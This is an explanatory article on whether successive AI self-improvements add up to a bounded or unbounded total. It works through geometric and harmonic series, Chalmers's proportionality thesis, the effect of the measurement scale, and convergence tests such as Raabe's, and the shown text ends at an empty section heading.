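# When successive AI self-improvements add up to a limited total

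## What it means for self-improvements to add up to a limited total

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system, or a research effort that uses one, produces a better system that then helps to produce the next. The idea dates from the 1960s, and most of the interest in it comes from the possibility of runaway growth, in which successive systems climb far beyond human ability. But improvements can also continue forever and add up to a limited total if they shrink quickly enough. The term does not imply either outcome. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it both to feedback loops that explode and to loops whose gains soon fizzle out, and includes cases where people still do almost all of the work.

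In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) pointed out that an AI system might improve itself infinitely many times while its intelligence changes only by a bounded amount. For example, if each generation improves by half the last change, the system never gets past double its starting intelligence.

Checking this takes only school arithmetic and a few terms. A generation is one pass through the improvement loop, from one system to its successor. The gain is how much the new system exceeds the old one on some stated scale. Walsh simply assumes that intelligence has such a scale, which is a large assumption, but the arithmetic depends on it. The running total is the sum of all the gains so far, and the current level is the starting level plus the running total.

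Suppose the starting level is 1, the first gain is 1/2, and each later gain is half the one before. The level then goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375, and after ten generations it is about 1.999. Every generation is better than the last, but each gain covers only half the remaining distance to 2, so the level gets arbitrarily close to 2 without ever reaching it. Such a process has a bounded total, meaning that the sum of its gains never exceeds some finite amount, however long it runs. The level it approaches, here 2, is its ceiling.

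Walsh's rule relates each gain to the previous one but doesn't set the size of the first gain, so it doesn't by itself imply that the system doubles. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... equals 2, which means a doubling only if the leading 1 is the starting level and the gains begin at 1/2. If the first gain is as large as the starting level, the gains alone add up to 2 and the system approaches three times its starting level. If the first gain is a tenth of the starting level, the system keeps improving forever but never gets more than 20% better. When each gain is half the previous one, the limit is the starting level plus twice the first gain.

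### Gains that shrink by a fixed ratio

Halving is one case of a more general pattern. Call the size of one gain divided by the size of the gain before it the gain ratio, q. In Walsh's example q is 1/2. If q stays the same from generation to generation and the first gain is g, the gains are g, gq, gq² and so on, and mathematicians call their sum a geometric series:

S = g + gq + gq² + gq³ + ...

Multiplying everything by q shifts each term one place along, so that qS = gq + gq² + gq³ + ... Subtracting this from the first line removes every term except g. That leaves S − qS = g, and therefore

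S = g / (1 − q).

The total of all gains, S, is the first gain, g, divided by one minus the gain ratio, q. The algebra behind this formula is valid only if S is finite. After n generations the running total is g(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q), which approaches a limit only if qⁿ approaches zero. For positive gains, this means q must be below 1. At q = 1 the gains never shrink, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

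The total is very sensitive to q when q is close to 1. The gains add up to twice the first gain when q is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9, a hundred times when it is 0.99, and a thousand times when it is 0.999. An observer comparing two neighbouring generations would have trouble telling a gain ratio of 0.99 from one of 0.999, even though the totals differ by a factor of ten.

### The assumption that shrinking gains deny

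The classic argument for runaway growth comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

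The argument's weak point is the word "better". In Walsh's halving sequence, every machine also designs a better one, yet the sequence stays below double the starting level. To conclude that the last machine is far beyond the first, the argument needs a further premise about how much better each machine is than the one before it.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets a minimum size for a significant improvement. He takes the first system that is more intelligent than any human and calls the gap between it and its creator δ. A later system counts as significantly more intelligent than its creator only if the gap between them is at least δ, so shrinking steps do not qualify. To justify the claim that steps of at least δ will continue, Chalmers relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis: gains in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity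 to design intelligent systems". He describes this as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Chalmers also considers reading δ as a ratio instead of a difference, which makes the consequence easy to compute. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the sequence passes 100 times its starting level in 49 generations. If the first gain is still 10% but each later gain is half the size of the one before, the sequence never passes 1.2 times its starting level. The first generation is identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the proportionality thesis holds afterwards.

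Chalmers finds the thesis plausible, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence. His main illustration compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the gap in their design ability is fairly small, yet Turing designs a computer and the average person designs nothing important. The example is suggestive, but it compares two designers at a single moment, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. It is not evidence about the fiftieth generation of a sequence in which each designer starts where the last one finished.

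Walsh doubts the thesis for two reasons. First, in the record of AI up to 2016, he saw plenty of easy progress at the start of a line of work and great difficulty afterwards. Second, being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability. He noted that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself; improvements to deep learning had come from people. The second reason is weaker now that better AI does feed back into the making of AI. Ord lists AI systems that have since designed a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices (the basic operation in neural networks), helped to write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. But the proportionality thesis also requires this feedback to be at least as strong, in proportion, at every later step.

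### Four outcomes

Even if the proportionality thesis fails, the total can grow without limit, as the numbers below show. In each row, the system starts at level 10 and the first gain is 1.

| How the gains behave | First four gains | Total gain after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | Limit of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow: each is 10% larger than the last | 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 | 15.9 | 137,796 | about 2.5 × 10⁴² | none |
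| Stay constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| Shrink slowly: gain number n is 1/n | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | none |
| Shrink fast: each is half the last | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.998 | just under 2 | just under 2 | 2 |

The row of growing gains illustrates the proportionality thesis. Its gains are those of a system that starts at level 10 and improves by 10% each time. Walsh thinks arguments for a singularity typically take for granted that each generation is better than the last by a roughly constant fraction.

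Gains of a constant size violate the ratio form of the proportionality thesis. If the first gain is 10% of the level at the time, the tenth is only about 5%. Yet the total has no limit, since enough equal gains will pass any level. Proportionality is therefore much more than unlimited growth requires, though it is sufficient if the sequence gets started and nothing interrupts it.

People most often confuse the bottom two rows. Both start with the same two gains, and in both every gain is smaller than the last, so both are cases of diminishing returns. The halving gains never add up to more than 2, but the total of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on (the harmonic series) eventually passes any given number. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) points out that many functions with diminishing returns, including the harmonic series, grow without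 limit. Ord reaches the same conclusion in a model of discrete generations. Unlimited growth in that model requires only that the total of the gains has no bound, which he calls the boundlessness condition, and adding 1/n on the nth trip round the loop satisfies it.

Yampolskiy's reply shows that diminishing returns don't by themselves imply a ceiling, but it doesn't quite refute Walsh, who wrote only that the overall change "could be bounded". The halving example is enough to prove that. Yampolskiy also suggests that returns are just as likely not to diminish at all, because a better system may make more valuable discoveries. He gives no evidence that the two outcomes are equally likely, and in earlier work he had expected improvements to become rarer and smaller after an initial burst. Whether the total is limited depends on how fast the gains shrink, which neither author measures for any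 actual system.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a research survey, treats "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims. A system in the halving row is recursively self-improving but not unboundedly so, because its improvements add up to a limited total.

Another source of confusion is that arguments about self-improvement often add up times as well as gains. Ord recounts a model that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The geometric formula gives a total of 2/(1 − 1/2), or four years, for infinitely many doublings. The waiting times have a finite sum but the gains in speed do not, so the model predicts infinite speed on a definite date. Ord proves that, for improvement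 in discrete generations, growth to infinity in a finite time requires both a finite total time and an unbounded total gain. If the total gain is bounded, shorter generations bring the system to its ceiling sooner but do not change the ceiling.

### High ceilings and slow climbs

A process without a ceiling may sound more powerful than a process with one. Over any period that matters, the reverse can be true.

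In the table's example of slowly shrinking gains, a system that starts at level 10 and gains 1/n in generation n needs 12,367 generations to double its level. Because its total has no limit, it will eventually reach 100 times its starting level, the multiple Chalmers uses to illustrate superintelligence, but the number of generations this takes has 430 digits. Ord's table of growth rates contains similar cases in continuous time, such as a capability that rises as the thousandth root of time. To double its level, it must run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as it has already run, so an observer would see almost no change, even though the growth has no limit.

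Now suppose a system has the same starting level of 10 and the same first gain of 1, but each gain is 99.9% of the one before. By the geometric formula, the gains add up to 1,000, so the ceiling is 1,010, or 101 times the starting level. This system is bounded, but it passes 100 times its starting level after about 4,600 generations. That would take about 4,600 years if each generation took a year, but only a little over six months if each took an hour.

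Chalmers's argument allows for a limited total. It needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Ord expects real growth to level off eventually, at a physical limit or well before one, and notes that the plateau may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. The process might still matter even if the ceiling is low. Chalmers argues that if returns diminish and intelligence rises only by a limited amount, a large increase in speed as well would still produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

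## Choosing the scale and the step

Whether gains add up to a limited total depends on the scale used to measure them. The same systems can have gains that halve with each step on one scale and double on another. *Against the singularity hypothesis* lists the choice of a quantity as the first part of any claim about runaway growth, before the claim that the quantity will accelerate. The total also depends on what counts as one step, which could be a generation of systems, a year or a fixed amount of research work.

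### The same systems on three scales

Suppose an AI system gets 80% of the steps in some line of work right, and its successors get 90%, 95% and 97.5% right. Each generation makes half as many errors as the one before. The gains in accuracy are 10, 5 and 2.5 percentage points, so the gain ratio q is 1/2. By the geometric formula, all the gains add up to 20 points, so the ceiling is 100%.

Another scale is the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for every failure. At 80% accuracy the odds are 4, and for the successors they are 9, 19 and 39. The gains are 5, 10 and 20. They double each time, so their total has no limit.

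A third scale is the length of job that the system can finish. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the number of steps, H, at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Setting s to 1/2 gives the number of consecutive steps that the system completes half the time. This number also roughly doubles with each generation.

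| Generations after the first system | Accuracy | Odds of success | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 95% | 19 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 39 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 5,119 | 3,549 |
| Limit | 100% | none | none |

The formula for job length assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show how far real models depart from them. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The best model, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, yet its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% would have kept it above 50% for 68 turns. Accuracy fell over the task partly because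 seeing their own earlier mistakes led the models to make more. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in this way. Accuracy on single steps is therefore a poor guide to the length of job a real system can finish, and testers have to measure that length directly.

### Scores with a maximum

If a score cannot go above 100, a system that starts at 80 can gain at most 20 points in total, however many times it improves. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove a version of this for AI agents that repeatedly revise their own code. If a quality score cannot exceed 1, and every round of revision raises it, the gains add up to at most 1 minus the starting score. The proof is short, and they see the difficulty in the assumption that quality has a fixed maximum, which an open-ended task would not satisfy.

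A score levels off near 100% whether the odds of success keep doubling or the system has almost stopped improving, so the plateau doesn't show whether the underlying ability has levelled off too.

A plateau well below the maximum is more informative. If accuracy levels off at 90%, the odds level off at 9 and the job length at 6.6 steps, so there is a ceiling on all three scales. Even then, the test may be causing the plateau, for instance if the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions.

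The computer scientist Marcus Hutter faced this problem with a formal measure of general intelligence. The measure, used in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), averages an agent's expected performance over all the environments it might face, giving simpler environments more weight. Every agent scores between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI scores highest. This upper limit appears to rule out an intelligence explosion.

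But Hutter also shows that a simple change of scale can remove the limit. He imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards the maximum of 1. If we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I) instead, its score goes to infinity. This formula turns the accuracies above into 5, 10, 20 and 40, which are also the average numbers of steps up to and including the first mistake. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because moving from 0.999 to 1 seems a tiny improvement rather than an infinite one. He adds that a tiny advantage near the top could still decide which of two agents survives.

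Ord uses a similar example to warn against scales without a maximum. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. If that time goes to infinity, the system has merely reached 100% reliability on the tasks being measured. He borrows a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure. The same objection applies to the odds in the table. If they grow without limit, the system approaches perfection at one kind of work but may still be unable to do anything else.

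### Elo ratings and the effect of logarithms

Researchers often compare game-playing programs by Elo rating, a system first designed for human chess players. In the underlying model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so doubling a player's strength always adds about 120 points.

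If a program doubles its strength every generation, its gains in strength keep growing, while its gains in Elo stay at 120 points. Ignoring draws, its winning percentage against a fixed opponent that starts out as its equal goes from 50 to 67, 80, 89 and 94, with a ceiling of 100. Ord observes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and that some papers contrast this with faster progress in other fields. He points out that the same record is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed player, and he sees no clear reason to prefer one description.

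Taking logarithms can even turn increasing returns into diminishing ones. In another of Ord's examples, a score rises as the tenth power of time, so it accelerates, while its logarithm rises more and more slowly. But taking logarithms cannot create a ceiling, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unlimited growth in either one implies unlimited growth in the other. Strength and Elo are similar in this sense, but Elo and winning percentage are not, because Elo can rise without limit while winning percentage cannot exceed 100%.

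The Elo scale has no maximum, but that doesn't guarantee unlimited growth in chess either. Hutter notes that there is a best possible way to play. If a fixed opponent sometimes drew against perfect play, the perfect player's rating relative to that opponent would be finite.

### What the philosophical arguments concede

Both sides of the debate about runaway growth accept that rescaling can change the conclusion. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, but calls this a mathematical quibble. Chalmers grants that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

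In the earlier case of 10% growth per generation, intelligence grows more than 100-fold in 49 generations. If it starts at 100, its base-10 logarithm only about doubles, from 2 to 4. Neither scale has a ceiling, but the gains are proportional on the original scale and constant on the logarithmic one, so the ratio form of the proportionality thesis holds only on the original scale.

Switching between accuracy and odds is a bigger problem for Chalmers's argument. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had set a minimum size, δ, for each increase. But δ is an amount on some scale. Suppose the move from 80% to 90% accuracy sets δ. In accuracy, δ is 10 points, so the next gain, of 5 points, is too small to count. In odds, δ is 5, and every later gain is larger. The same systems therefore meet Chalmers's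 condition when measured in odds but not when measured in accuracy.

Chalmers responds to the problem of rescaling by restricting his argument to measures that fit an intuitive idea of intelligence. Neither he nor Walsh gives a test for recognising a suitable scale, and a less intuitive measure can lead to a very different conclusion. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks idealised agents by the ordinal numbers (numbers that continue the count past infinity) whose codes they can recognise. It proves that an agent with certain knowledge about another agent must rank above it. On this measure, a designer with that knowledge of its own creation would always outrank the creation, and the paper presents its results as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The theorem may well be right, but its relevance depends on whether this ranking is closely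 related to the ability to build better AI.

### The capacity that feeds back and the capacity people care about

Chalmers also restates his argument without the word "intelligence", and this version is more useful for choosing a scale. It distinguishes two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity people care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science. He suggests programming ability as an example of G and some specific reasoning ability as an example of H.

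For increases in G to raise H, the two have to be linked. Chalmers requires only that, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level. H need not rise in proportion to G, but it must have no ceiling as G grows.

That condition can fail. Suppose G doubles from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, while H, the percentage of some set of problems that the system solves, equals 100 − 50/G. H then rises from 50 to 75, 87.5 and 93.75, but never reaches 100. Ord suggests that something like this could happen in practice. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a program can check. On problems without such a check, performance might stall even if computing efficiency rose without limit.

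H can also keep rising while G levels off, if something else contributes to H. Suppose G is the quality of a system's designs, and it goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, with a ceiling of 2. If hardware makes each generation twice as fast as the last, and H is quality multiplied by speed, H goes from 1 to 3, 7 and 15. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists did in five years. In practice, its abilities would far exceed those of humans, even if its methods were close to the best possible.

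The self-improvement loop runs through G, which suggests choosing the scale on which a generation's ability enters the production of the next generation. Suppose a laboratory's research consists of long projects, each of which a single wrong step would ruin. When the system's accuracy per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, it can finish projects about twice as long, so job length is the relevant scale. If the research instead consists of many independent one-step experiments, the same improvement yields only 2.6% more successful experiments, so accuracy is the relevant scale and the benefit to the next generation soon fades.

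Some economic models of AI research already follow this rule. In the version that Ord describes, the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by the software's computational efficiency. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so efficiency enters production directly. But the model leaves out improvements in how intelligent each researcher is. Ord says it describes an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion.

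The main objection to the rule is that there is no agreed measure of research ability. Ord points out that researchers disagree about which tasks to include, how to weight them, and whether to count ability itself or ability per unit of data and computing power. Even an agreed ranking of AI systems wouldn't show how much better one system was than the next. The rule is also somewhat circular, because finding out which of the two laboratories a real one resembles means observing how its output responds to better AI, and that already requires a measure of better AI. Which laboratory it resembles may also change over time, for instance if the bottleneck shifts from writing code to choosing experiments.

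For these reasons, results are worth reporting on a second scale as well, preferably one without a maximum if the first has one. If a ceiling appears on both scales, well below any maximum, rescaling alone is unlikely to explain it. If it appears on only one, anyone claiming the ceiling is real needs to justify the choice of that scale.

### Generations, years and research effort

Changing the step is less drastic than changing the scale, because it alters the gain ratio but not the total gain. Suppose successive generations gain 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, and so on. The gain ratio is 1/2 and the total is 20. Someone who counts only every second system as a new generation sees gains of 15, 3.75 and so on. The ratio is now 1/4, but the total is still 15/(1 − 1/4) = 20.

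A gain ratio therefore means little unless its step is known, and real generations can be hard to count. Ord lists improvement loops that take seconds (rewriting the software around a model), months (improving the main training process) or decades (replacing the technology that prints chips). He notes that some loops have no clear generations.

Measuring steps in calendar time avoids the counting problem but creates another. Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers gains 10 points in every generation, but each generation takes twice as long as the one before.

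| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Years taken | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gain per year | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Gain per 100 researcher-years | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Suppose a laboratory gains 10 points with each generation, and the first generation takes one year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The total has no limit, though it takes 1,023 years to reach 100 points. Over the first four generations, the laboratory gains 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points per year. Treating these rates as the gains of four successive years would wrongly suggest a halving series with a total of 20. The laboratory has in fact gained 40 points after four generations, because it gains 5 points a year for two years, then 2.5 a year for four years, and so on. If each generation instead took half as long as the one before,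 the same constant gains would become 10, 20, 40 and 80 points per year.

Suppose the laboratory doubles its staff for each generation, and twice as many researchers finish the same work in half the time. Every generation then takes one year and the gain per year stays at 10, but the gain per 100 researcher-years still halves with each generation. The yearly gain stays constant only because the laboratory keeps adding people, and it will fall if the hiring stops.

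Once AI systems do the research, effort becomes hard to define. If they think ten times as fast as people, they do ten years of work in one calendar year. Hutter describes an extreme case, a simulated society that keeps speeding up along with its surroundings. Outsiders see it accelerate, but its inhabitants notice no change.

Whether gains appear to shrink can also depend on whether they are measured per unit of computing power or per unit of AI labour. Suppose a laboratory uses the same chips every year, gains 10 points a year, and doubles the efficiency of its software each year. Its gain per unit of computing power is constant, but its gain per unit of AI labour halves every year, because the same chips do twice as much research for the same 10 points. One needs the gain per unit of computing power to find out how far a fixed stock of chips can carry the process, and the gain per unit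 of labour to find out whether the research problems are getting harder.

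## How fast gains must shrink for the total to be finite

Once someone has chosen a scale and a step, each generation has a definite gain, and arithmetic determines whether the gains have a finite total. The gains must shrink towards zero, because if infinitely many of them exceed some fixed size, however small, their total grows without limit. But the terms of the harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on) also shrink towards zero, and their sum still grows without limit. So the gains must shrink quickly enough, and it is difficult to say how quickly that is.

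Whether the total is finite depends only on how the gains shrink in the long run. Changing the first million gains can make a finite total larger or smaller, but it cannot make it infinite, nor can it make an infinite total finite.

### Gains of 1/n raised to a power

Gains of 1/n have no finite total, which we can show by grouping them into blocks that double in length. The gains 1/3 and 1/4 are each at least 1/4, so together they exceed 1/2. The next four, from 1/5 to 1/8, are each at least 1/8, so they also exceed 1/2. The same is true of the next eight and of every later block, so the total eventually passes any number. It grows very slowly, because each block takes twice as many generations as the one before to add a similar amount. A million gains add up to about 14.4, and a billion to about 21.3.

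Grouping gains into blocks also shows whether the total is finite when gain number n is 1/nᵖ for some power p. The blocks start at generations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The block that starts at generation 2ᵏ contains 2ᵏ gains, none larger than 1/(2ᵏ)ᵖ, so it adds at most 2ᵏ/(2ᵏ)ᵖ. These upper limits form a geometric series with ratio 2¹⁻ᵖ. If p is above 1, the ratio is below 1 and the total is finite. If p is 1 or less, every gain is at least 1/n, so the total has no limit.

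| Power p | Total after 1,000 generations | After a million | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 30.4 | none |
| 1 | 7.49 | 14.4 | none |
| 1.01 | 7.25 | 13.5 | 100.6 |
| 1.1 | 5.57 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 1.644 | 1.645 | 1.645 |

After a million generations, the totals for p = 1 and p = 1.01 differ by less than 7%, but only the total for p = 1.01 has a limit. Even when a limit exists, the total can approach it very slowly. With p = 1.1, the total reaches about three quarters of its limit after a million generations, and reaching 99% takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

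### Reading the answer off the gain ratio

Real gains rarely follow a formula as neat as 1/nᵖ, so tests that use only the gain ratio q are useful. When q is constant, the total is finite if q is below 1. When q varies, the ratio test uses the value that q approaches. If that value is below 1, say 0.8, then from some generation onwards q stays below 0.9, and the gains shrink faster than a geometric series with ratio 0.9, which has a finite total. If q approaches a value above 1, the gains eventually grow and the total has no limit.

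If q, the ratio of each gain to the previous one, approaches 1, the ratio test is inconclusive. At generation 100, q is about 0.990 for gains of 1/n and about 0.980 for gains of 1/n². In both cases q stays below 1 and approaches 1, but only the gains of 1/n² have a finite total.

Joseph Ludwig Raabe introduced a test for this case in 1832. It measures how quickly q approaches 1, by multiplying the shortfall by the generation number:

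R = n(1 − q)

The total is finite if R approaches a value above 1 and grows without limit if R approaches a value below 1. For gains of 1/n, R is 0.99 at generation 100 and approaches 1, the only value at which this test, like the ratio test, is inconclusive. For gains of 1/n², R is 1.97 at generation 100 and approaches 2. In general, R approaches p for gains of 1/nᵖ. *The Case for Raabe's Test* (2018) describes the test as a hidden comparison with gains of this kind, just as the ratio test is with a geometric series.

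At the dividing line between a finite and an infinite total, each gain is 1% smaller than the one before around generation 100, and 0.1% smaller around generation 1,000. If gains instead shrink by 2% per generation around generation 100, by 0.2% around generation 1,000, and so on in the same pattern, the total is finite even though neighbouring gains become almost equal.

Raabe's test also gives an estimate of how much improvement is still to come. If R approaches a value p above 1, *Regular Variation and Raabe* (2018) gives the sum of the current gain and all later ones as roughly n times the current gain, divided by p − 1. For p = 1.1 at generation 100, the current gain is 0.0063 and the formula gives 6.3, about 60% of the total. If we instead assumed that q would stay at its present value of 0.989, the geometric formula would give 0.58, which is too low by a factor of almost 11.

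### The logarithmic ladder

Among powers of n, 1/n is the borderline between finite and infinite totals, but a series whose terms shrink faster than 1/n can still have an infinite total. *Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series* (Niculescu and Prăjitură, 2012) recounts how Niels Henrik Abel showed this with the series whose nth term is 1/(n ln n), starting at n = 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying the nth term by n leaves 1/ln n, which goes to zero, yet the total grows without limit. Abel's example refuted a claim Louis Olivier had made a year earlier, in 1827, that a decreasing series of positive terms has a finite total exactly when n times the nth term goes to zero.

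If the gain at generation n is 1/(n ln n), the total grows without limit. In the block of 2ᵏ gains that starts at generation 2ᵏ, n is roughly 2ᵏ and ln n is roughly 0.69k, so the block adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/k. The block totals therefore shrink like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, which has no finite sum. If the gains are 1/(n (ln n)²) instead, the block totals shrink like 1/k² and the sum is finite, about 2.11.

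The same step can be repeated indefinitely, with another logarithmic factor each time. For example, gains of 1/(n ln n ln ln n) have no finite total, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes the total finite. Raabe's R approaches exactly 1 for all these series, so his test does not show which totals are finite. *Extension of the Bertrand-De Morgan test and its application* (2019) places Raabe's test in a hierarchy with finer tests that mathematicians have devised for such cases.

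These totals grow so slowly that whether they are finite or infinite makes no practical difference. A million gains of 1/(n ln n) add up to 3.4, and the number of generations needed to reach 10 has more than 4,300 digits. Niculescu and Prăjitură give a more extreme example from the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Gains of 1/(n ln n (ln ln n)²), starting at n = 3, have a finite total of about 38.43, but the number of terms that must be added one by one to get the first two decimals right has about 3 × 10⁸⁶ digits.

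The correct half of Olivier's claim is that if the gains never increase and their total is finite, then n times the nth gain must go to zero. So if the gains keep decreasing but n times the nth gain settles at some positive number, the total has no limit.

The rule can fail if the gains sometimes jump. In an example from Niculescu and Prăjitură, the nth term is (ln n)/n when n is a perfect square and 1/n² otherwise. If these were the gains of an AI system, generation 10,000 would be a breakthrough, with a gain about 92,000 times as large as those just before and after it. Such breakthroughs would continue forever, and n times the gain would reach a new high at each one, but they would be rare enough for the total to be finite, about 2.44.

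### Why there is no exact dividing line

Each rung of the ladder comes closer to the boundary between finite and infinite totals, but no series lies on the boundary. Abel proved that no single rate of shrinkage can replace 1/n and make Olivier's claim true. The Abel–Dini theorem, which builds on Abel's work, gives a method for getting closer to the boundary from any starting series.

When gains have no finite total, dividing each one by the running total up to and including it produces new gains that also have no finite total, even though the divisor grows without limit. *Landau's converse to Hölder's inequality* (Nathanson, 2024) gives a short proof. Because the original total has no limit, for any generation k there is a later generation m by which the running total has more than doubled. The original gains after k, up to and including m, therefore make up more than half of the running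 total at m. Each of these gains is divided by a running total no larger than the one at m, so the new gains in this stretch add up to more than 1/2. The same argument can be repeated from m onwards without end, adding more than 1/2 each time.

If the original gains are all 1, the running total is n, and dividing each gain by it gives 1/n. The running total of 1/n is close to ln n, so repeating the step gives gains close to 1/(n ln n). A third application gives gains close to 1/(n ln n ln ln n). All of these gains still have infinite totals. By the same theorem, dividing by the running total raised to any power above 1 gives a finite total. Gains with infinite totals and gains with finite totals can therefore both be derived from a system that improves by the same amount each time.

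A similar method shows that for any gains with a finite total, there are others that shrink more slowly and also have a finite total. It divides each gain by the square root of the amount still to come, including that gain. For gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the amounts still to come are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so the new gains start 0.5, 0.354, 0.25. The gain ratio rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, but the total is still finite, at about 1.71. In general, each new gain is at most twice the drop in the square root of the remaining amount, and those drops cannot add up to more than the square root of the original total, so the new total is finite too. Khanmohammadi and Khanmohamadi (2020), in *From Uniform Boundedness to the Boundary Between Convergence and Divergence*, trace the question of where the boundary between finite and infinite totals lies to Abel, Ulisse Dini and Paul du Bois-Reymond.

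A series can grow more slowly than every series on the logarithmic ladder and still have no finite total. Du Bois-Reymond proved that for any infinite list of series without finite totals, each growing more slowly than the one before, there is another series without a finite total that grows more slowly than all of them.

A test published by Ernst Kummer in 1835 can in principle determine whether any given series of positive terms has a finite total. *On Kummer's test of convergence and its relation to basic comparison tests* (2016) explains that the test requires an auxiliary sequence of positive numbers, and that one choice of this sequence gives Raabe's test. If the total is finite, one sequence that always works is the amount still to come after each gain, divided by that gain, but calculating it requires already knowing the total.

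For self-improving AI, "faster than 1/n" is therefore a good rule of thumb but not exact. The total is finite if the gains eventually stay below 1/nᵖ for some fixed p above 1, and infinite if they eventually stay above 1/n. The exceptions lie in the narrow band between these bounds. There, as Hardy's example shows, an observer could not tell a finite total from an infinite one in any realistic number of generations, and the difference would matter little in practice.

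### When gains are percentages

People often describe AI progress in percentages, and percentage gains multiply. If the successive gains are g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, written as fractions, the level after all of them is the starting level times

(1 + g₁)(1 + g₂)(1 + g₃)...

This product is finite exactly when the sum of the g's is finite. Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, plus all the g's, plus other positive terms, so the product is at least 1 plus the sum and is infinite if the sum is. Because 1 + g is never more than eᵍ, the product is at most e raised to the power of the sum, so it is finite if the sum is.

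To illustrate how his proportionality thesis might fail, Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These percentages add up to 20%, so the final level must lie between 1.2 and e⁰·² (about 1.221) times the starting level. Multiplying out gives 1.214, a total gain of about 21%. This is slightly more than the 20% that results when the absolute gains halve, because here each percentage applies to a higher level than the one before. The first five generations produce a gain of 20.6%.

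Now suppose each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation number: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The first two figures match Chalmers's, and the third differs by less than one percentage point. But the sum of these percentages grows without limit, so the level does too.

| Generations | Gain if each percentage is half the last | Gain if the percentage is 10% divided by n |
|---|---|---|
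| 2 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 4 | 19.9% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 33% |
| 100 | 21.4% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 21.4% | 110% |
| Limit | 21.4% | none |

The second system needs about 620 generations to double its starting level and about six billion to reach ten times that level. If each generation took a day, doubling would take less than two years, but the tenfold increase would take more than 16 million years.

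Percentage gains have a finite sum exactly when absolute gains do, so either can be used to determine whether there is a ceiling. A percentage gain is an absolute gain divided by the current level, and the Abel–Dini theorem implies that dividing by this growing total cannot turn an infinite sum into a finite one. Someone who records only percentages can therefore apply all the tests above to them directly.

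### McDermott's objection and Chalmers's reply

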